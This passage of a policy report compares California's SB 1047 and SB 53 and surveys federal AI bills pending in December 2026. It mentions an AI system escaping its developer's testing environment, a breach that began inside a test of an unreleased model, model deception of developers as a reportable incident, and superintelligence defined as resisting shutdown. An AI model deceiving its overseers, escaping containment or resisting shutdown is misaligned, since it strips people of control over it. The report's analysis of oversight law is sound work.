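The two California bills provide a closer comparison because they had the same author and went to the same governor. Both dealt with weapons, cyberattacks and models acting without human control, yet Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53. SB 53 emphasized transparency more but also required much less of developers, so comparing the bills cannot separate the effect of the change in argument from the effect of the lighter requirements. The lighter requirements seem the better explanation, since Newsom signed SB 53 even though it named catastrophic risks.

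### Federal bills pending in December 2026

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July, would bring much of the state approach into federal law. It defines catastrophic risk using the same thresholds for deaths and damage as SB 53 and almost the same three routes to that harm. It would also make a model's deception of its developer a reportable incident if the deception subverts the developer's controls and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

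The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of duties:

- Every developer of a model above 10²⁶ operations reports critical safety incidents and publishes information about its models.
- Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years also publish a safety framework and have a yearly audit.
- Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years also hire a licensed verification organisation to assess them continuously.

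A verification organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development or use for up to 45 days based on a preliminary finding, or 90 days based on a final one. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. No other federal official could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic had none of these protections in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used an export control letter against it.

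However, the bill's standard for acceptable risk is lenient. The verification organisation asks whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a model expected to bring enormous profits or medical advances could pass despite a considerable risk of disaster.

Trahan's reworked version would let stronger state laws stand and would also cover recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build further AI with few people involved. Lau and colleagues report that developers would have to disclose recursive self-improvement and submit to audits of it. By 29 November, Trahan had released only a summary, according to Broadband Breakfast.

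The bill's sponsors argued for it differently than Pritzker did for his law. When they published an earlier draft in June, Trahan spoke first of threats to national security and then of safety and jobs. Erin Houchin, a Republican supporter, warned that a patchwork of state laws could cause the US to fall behind China (MeriTalk, *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*). In July, Houchin cited an AI system that had just broken out of its developer's testing environment and said guardrails were needed "to stay ahead of our adversaries" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan). Obernolte promised protection from catastrophic risk, clear rules and continued American leadership in AI (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

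Illinois politicians spoke of accountability when arguing for these duties, while members of Congress spoke of adversaries when arguing for similar ones. This suggests that politicians fit their arguments to their audience, and that those arguments are a poor guide to what a bill requires.

The American AI Security Act, a November bill from Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, depends much more on security. It would require developers to give the NSA at least 30 days to examine a powerful model before release, and generally to follow the agency's recommendations. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* lists cyber, chemical, biological and radiological threats among the subjects of these reviews, but not loss of control. That fits the critics' fear that security agencies will overlook misalignment, although one bill is weak evidence for a general pattern.

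Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which directly addresses loss of control, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach. The bill would require companies to be able to shut down their most powerful systems and would let the Homeland Security Department order them to do so after a serious incident. But it covers systems offered to customers and incidents outside structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The breach began inside a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it. Representative Suhas Subramanyam instead asked for language on containing models to be added to the FRONTIER Act, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026).

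The most far-reaching bill, from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. The bill's definition of superintelligence includes the ability to keep running when a person tries to shut the system down, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

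Anthropic has circulated a much narrower draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government would have to ask a federal judge to block a model, and could do so only over a near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape would cause mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage.

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a combined AI bill ready for a vote in December. Any bill not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
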